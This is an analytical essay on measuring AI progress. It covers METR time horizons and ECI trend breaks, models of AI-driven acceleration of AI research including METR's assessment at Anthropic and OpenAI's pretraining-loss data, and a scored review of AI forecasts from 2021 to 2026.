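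Later data are consistent with this. Epoch AI's analysis of scores up to August 2026 found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 14 points is about 70% of the difference between them.

The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Developers began to use much more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they let models do more computation per answer, and Epoch AI's test can't separate the two effects. The test also can't firmly rule out a gradual acceleration, since several curves of that kind predicted almost as well as a single break. After a single break, the new rate would hold over the next few years, while under a gradual acceleration it would keep rising. There is some evidence of a further rise at one company. METR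 estimated that models there were improving at about twice their earlier pace by October 2026, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. So the acceleration may be much smaller in other kinds of work. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

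### Task times and fitted curves

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of any milestone by about five months if horizons double every four months.

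Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, they finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, and the estimates of recent models' horizons are too low. The timings are also weakest for long tasks. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

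The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The AI models' results matched the contractors' times. By that comparison, a task that takes a newcomer two hours may take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

METR's formula is another source of error because it assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose normally. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

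Leading models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the choice of tasks could explain some of the apparent speed-up in METR's chart. It would not explain the break in the ECI, which doesn't use task lengths.

### Reliability and ordinary work

A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to a programmer who can quickly test its code, but much other work needs greater reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Extending the fitted curve, with a β of 0.86, gives a 95% horizon about 31 times shorter than the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon about 210 times shorter. For o3, these horizons would be three and a half minutes and half a minute. These figures are only illustrative, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high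 success rates.

The tasks are also less messy than most people's work. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR's later work on other subjects, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, also found exponential trends but very different horizons. Even in programming, passing an automatic test isn't always enough. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half the code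 that passed.

The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the resulting gap is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, everyday research work would lag METR's trend by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, and the trend would be a useful early warning. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern continues, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend won't predict when ordinary work will be automated.

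### An arbitrary vertical scale

Any claim that progress is speeding up needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, just as a rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same increase as one from 20 to 21. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Suppose the best model scores 10, 20 and 30 in successive years. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the models in the same order but turns steady progress into acceleration.

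The objection is right about capability in general. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The time horizon has a real unit, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of time aren't equal gains in ability. Still, a statement such as "the length of task that models complete has doubled" doesn't require a scale of general capability. The 2024 break is also harder to dismiss as a distortion because it appears on scales built in different ways, at about the time developers changed how they trained models. However, those scales all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which weakens the evidence.

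None of these charts shows what the results cost, either. A developer can often raise a model's score by paying for more computation per task, so a rising line may partly reflect rising spending. A model that completes an eight-hour task for $20 is a different product from one that does it for $2,000, even if their horizons are equal. In July 2026 Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare models whose performance depends on spending.

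### Running out of tasks

METR's measure began to fail in early 2026 because the best models could do nearly every task in its set. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

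Making longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a 167-hour task would take 668 hours, over a quarter of all the human time in the original study. Four attempts at each of thirty such tasks would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, but then the latest models' horizons depend on task lengths that nobody has checked.

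METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, adding tasks with much longer estimated times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast gains, but also that they have become harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, since going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes just over two doublings. That is a year before the start of the range Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated, mid-2028 to mid-2031.

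In the same update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

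Such ratings are harder to turn into a trend than times or test scores. Staff have to read each design and may disagree about it, and nobody can say how many doublings separate those two grades. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. Measurement is therefore getting worse for both long tasks, which have fewer reliable timings, and open-ended ones, which have no agreed unit.

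### Counting discoveries

Researchers can get around the shortage of tasks by looking for AI's effects in the world. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR study of 14 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This measure has no maximum score and doesn't require timing people as they make discoveries.

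A discovery rate depends on both what AI can do and how much people use it. If researchers report twice as many software flaws in a year, the tools may have improved, or more people may be searching because companies pay larger rewards. A simple count also gives a minor result the same weight as a famous theorem. Because people need time to adopt a new model and check what it finds, discoveries lag behind test scores. They are better suited to confirming that a rise in scores has had practical effects than to giving early warning.

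### How steady the trend is

Progress has been steady only in the sense that the leading models' time horizons lie near a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the slope of that line has changed at least once. Extending the older ECI trend from February 2025 would have given a best score of about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That error is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

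In December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models, o1 scored about eight points above the old trend line. One model wasn't enough to be sure that the slope had changed, but a forecaster who kept checking could have begun to revise the forecast dates within months. Anyone preparing oversight on the old schedule would then have had to work more than twice as fast.

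## AI that speeds up AI research, and the faster trend of 2026

AI progress can speed up if AI systems take over part of the research that improves them. Good expected this feedback to end in an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's model of it left out how quickly discoveries get harder, and a group of economists has since added that factor and tried to estimate it for AI.

### Whether the feedback fades or runs away

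Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, A has tripled. Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI systems that do research work, and the computation spent on experiments. Efficiency then improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

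where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery and β how quickly discoveries get harder. If both equal 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the one before.

The feedback comes in because higher efficiency yields a more capable model, which adds to R. With the number of people and chips held constant, progress speeds up on its own if

(λ/β) × 6.5 × s > 1

where s is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 6.5 comes from past models, in which doubling training compute added about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 × ln 2). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency does the same. They put λ/β at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The threshold for s is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

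The table works through three values of s, with λ and β both equal to 1.

| Extra effort per ECI point | 6.5 × s | Effort after A doubles | Time for successive doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 1.5 times | 12, 16, 21, 28 months |
| 15.4% | 1.0 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 months |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 months |

In the first row, AI raises research effort by half, but the next doubling takes twice as much work, so that doubling takes a third longer. In the last row, effort grows faster than the difficulty, so the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings in a little over five years. Something the model holds constant would have to change before that happened.

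The 9% is the team's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added much more than the early ones.

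The comparison also depends heavily on λ/β. Another estimate in the paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would already be enough for a runaway.

In a July note on the work, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. METR avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to growth that needs no people. It lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration is possible.

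### Limited chips for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. An AI system that proposes a hundred good experiments a day is therefore of limited use to a company that only has enough chips to run ten.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, gives one estimate of this limit using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 (Kwa, 2026). With the same chips, doubling the speed takes 3.5 times as much labour, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 66 times as much.

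Under that formula, adding labour can raise the speed of research without limit. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit. For example, suppose speed equals 2/(1/labour + 1/compute) and both inputs start at 1. If compute stays at 1, even unlimited labour only doubles the speed.

The historical record hasn't settled which kind of formula is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers on whether labour can replace compute.

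Cunningham and colleagues describe two further limits. The first is that AI may improve only some parts of the training process. They expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. It can't fall by more than 50% until somebody improves the other step, so research could speed up and then slow down. The second limit is that some new methods help only in very large training runs. Automated researchers could discover many of these and gain little until the company bought more chips.

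Choosing better experiments would let a company get more research out of the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that compared the AI research decisions of people and Claude models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

If better decisions doubled what a company learned from each chip, the effect would be like having twice as many chips, and by Greenblatt's formula research would go about 37% faster. But a 64% win rate doesn't measure how much computation the better decisions saved. METR also found that models are still poor at designing new tests of AI systems, so choosing the next step towards a set goal may be easier for them than deciding what is worth measuring.

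### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the feedback inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

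The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum thread, gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The 1.9 estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the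 estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, instead of 1.9 times. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

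METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

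A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this on 5 November, nearly four months later. At METR's estimated pace, AI advanced as much in that time as it would have in about seven months at the older pace.

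A forecaster can't infer from a doubled pace alone whether AI's help is above or below the threshold for a runaway, because Anthropic was hiring people and adding chips throughout, and the threshold concerns what would happen if it stopped. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, looks for evidence in each link of the loop. He now thinks that each ECI point adds much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind less about how much chips limit progress. Anthropic sped up though its training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

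### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It calculated the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure.

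*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, plots the losses against release dates and fits two straight lines, one before February 2026 and one after. The loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but under five months at the new one.

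But the new line covers only about nine months, and loss falls in steps when a company trains a larger or better base model. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That step of 0.08 is about as large as the fall along METR's first line over more than three years. A line drawn through a short period with one or two such steps will be steep.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a curve showing that loss has fallen over time at Anthropic too. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Outsiders had typically estimated more. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

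Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found the same effect among open-weight reasoning models. With pretraining loss held fixed, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the group's best scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

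The opposite mismatch also occurs. OpenAI's loss record broke from its trend in 2026, but the ECI did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model with a higher loss could narrow the gap on tests by reasoning more productively before it answers. The loss record alone suggests that progress sped up sevenfold, but no broad measure of capability shows such a speedup.

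### What made progress faster

The case that AI speeds up research is strongest at Anthropic from early 2026. Kwa starts from the company's report that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Greenblatt's formula then converts this increase into the speed of research with the same chips. The table shows the results of the same steps for the earlier quarters.

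| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

On these numbers, AI's help was too small in late 2025 to nearly double the pace of progress, but large enough by the following spring to explain most of the speed-up. METR also thought that other factors probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. The figures could easily be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job and people use it to build things they would not have written by hand. Kwa also notes that his colleagues at METR disagree with parts of his analysis, and that in April Anthropic put its own overall speed-up "well short of" a doubling.

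AI help on this scale can't account for OpenAI's loss record, because doubling the pace of research might double the rate at which loss falls, but that rate rose sevenfold.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, suggests that a backlog of pretraining research explains that record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, brought together two years of research. The company then had far more chips than its previous pretraining runs had used, and several larger runs could follow within months. gw thinks this should be the default explanation unless someone finds a better one.

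A backlog at OpenAI fits both the timing and the size of the change well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at about 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year on average. That is about double the rate before February 2026, much less than a factor of seven. But the backlog can't explain why Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025.

Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist (2024), argued in November 2026 in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that each company's ECI trend has sped up only once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI's sped up in 2024 with the first reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later.

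This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since OpenAI's acceleration is already in the earlier period. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that it expanded the training to a similar scale only months later. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show this. Reinforcement learning also cannot directly lower a loss that OpenAI measures before reinforcement learning begins.

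Model size may explain part of Anthropic's rise. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the company's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the scores quite well and allows for both a one-off gain from a larger model and a smaller continuing acceleration. With so few models on the chart, it's hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change in slope.

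Steady growth in compute is a poor explanation for the faster trend at either company. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a company that had been multiplying its compute by four each year would need to multiply it by about 16,000 (4⁷) each year to make loss fall seven times as fast. A company that had left chips unused could catch up for a while by using them, which is part of gw's account. Better data is harder to rule out, because Patel and Han found that data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining up to 2025 than better models did, and no comparable test covers the leading models of 2026.

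I don't think this evidence can safely be reduced to a single number. I think a backlog explains most of the bend in OpenAI's loss, while AI's help and late reinforcement learning both contributed at Anthropic. Public data isn't enough to determine how much each of those two contributed.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The next few models will help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a one-time speedup, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate. If AI's help is the main cause, the rate itself should keep rising as the models improve, unless chips or data limit it.

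Companies could answer more of this question from their own records. The training compute of each model since 2024 would show how much progress came from larger runs. Model scores before and after reinforcement learning, along with the compute used for it, would show when that stage began to grow rapidly at each company. Developers could also train small models on every combination of old and new data and methods, as Patel and Han did with public recipes.

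Measuring AI's help directly would take an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, possibly using AI labour in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They would also like companies to publish how much of their research budget goes on running AI models. OpenAI released part of this in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so nobody outside the company can tell how much research effort AI was adding. The share could have grown from 0.1% to 10%, for example, or from 0.5% to 50%.

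## Dated forecasts and how they turned out, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters can use evidence that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a company's plans or the difficulty of an open problem. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough dated forecasts about AI to check how much this evidence helps.

### Scoring a probability

An event given a 10% chance may still happen, so "right" and "wrong" are poor grades for a probability forecast. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 (0.9²) and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25.

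Under this rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying so (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01), against 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. A single bad score is little evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Judging a forecaster takes many independent questions, which are scarce in AI because one advance can raise the scores on every benchmark at once.

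### Two contests

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters on Hypermind predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% by June 2022.

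Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, so neither surprised him much. The Hypermind crowd's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, which was far too low. Steinhardt had worked out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%, so forecasters could have avoided part of that error by reading the research.

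The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on varied earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

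| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scored as a yes-or-no question, that cost the superforecasters 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

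General caution about technology doesn't explain these errors, because the participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the program's.

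### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in the year after barely changing in six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

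The dates also depend heavily on the wording. Researchers who named the year by which they saw an even chance put that year 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The 13-year shift is better evidence than any of the dates, because the wording stayed the same.

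The survey also asked about solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast put that 27 years away, in about 2050. By the next round, in December 2024, the forecast had slipped to about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both are Millennium problems, so the forecasts were more than two decades too late.

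Forecasters with later information did little better. In *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted in August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027. That forecast would have a squared error of 0.81. Some gave low numbers because nobody can collect the prize until two years after publication. Others doubted that AI was capable of it, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who saw the progress coming. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

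A forecasting question with strict enough criteria could still be unresolved. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), for example, requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with numbers that readers could check as the months passed. In it, AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a garbled but reasonable history of the four years that followed. This is not an independent review, because the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, worked on the new scenario.

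The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because the forecast has a long tail. A year can be more likely than any other even if most of the probability falls after it.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted for April 2027, 24 months after the scenario's publication, would come after 37 months, in May 2028. At 75%, it would come in December 2027.

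The scenario overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for its largest company.

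The grade also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Coding time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's model.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates by years as new data came in. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of fast progress in coding agents (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

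The biggest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given an even chance of this happening before 2029.

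The team calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

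If METR's estimate is right, even people who expected faster progress than almost anyone else were surprised by its speed. They moved their forecast dates by a year or more, largely because of a single report about one company.

### Which way the errors run

Some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one correct forecast was of the olympiad gold. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.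 Amodei also predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That broader prediction, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, is still open.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else, including Todd, expected slower progress than actually occurred. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% in September 2026.

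Since 2021, forecasts have mostly underestimated progress on mathematics and other work with checkable answers, and overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers or surpass people at everything. However, progress fell short of forecasts on some tests with checkable answers, including SWE-bench Verified and, in Steinhardt's first contest, a test of how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberately altered pictures.

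The many forecasts that underestimated progress are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests, because they share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Someone who did that on ten benchmarks would score badly on all ten because of one misjudgement. Forecasters who have now switched to the faster trend will be too optimistic if it slows.

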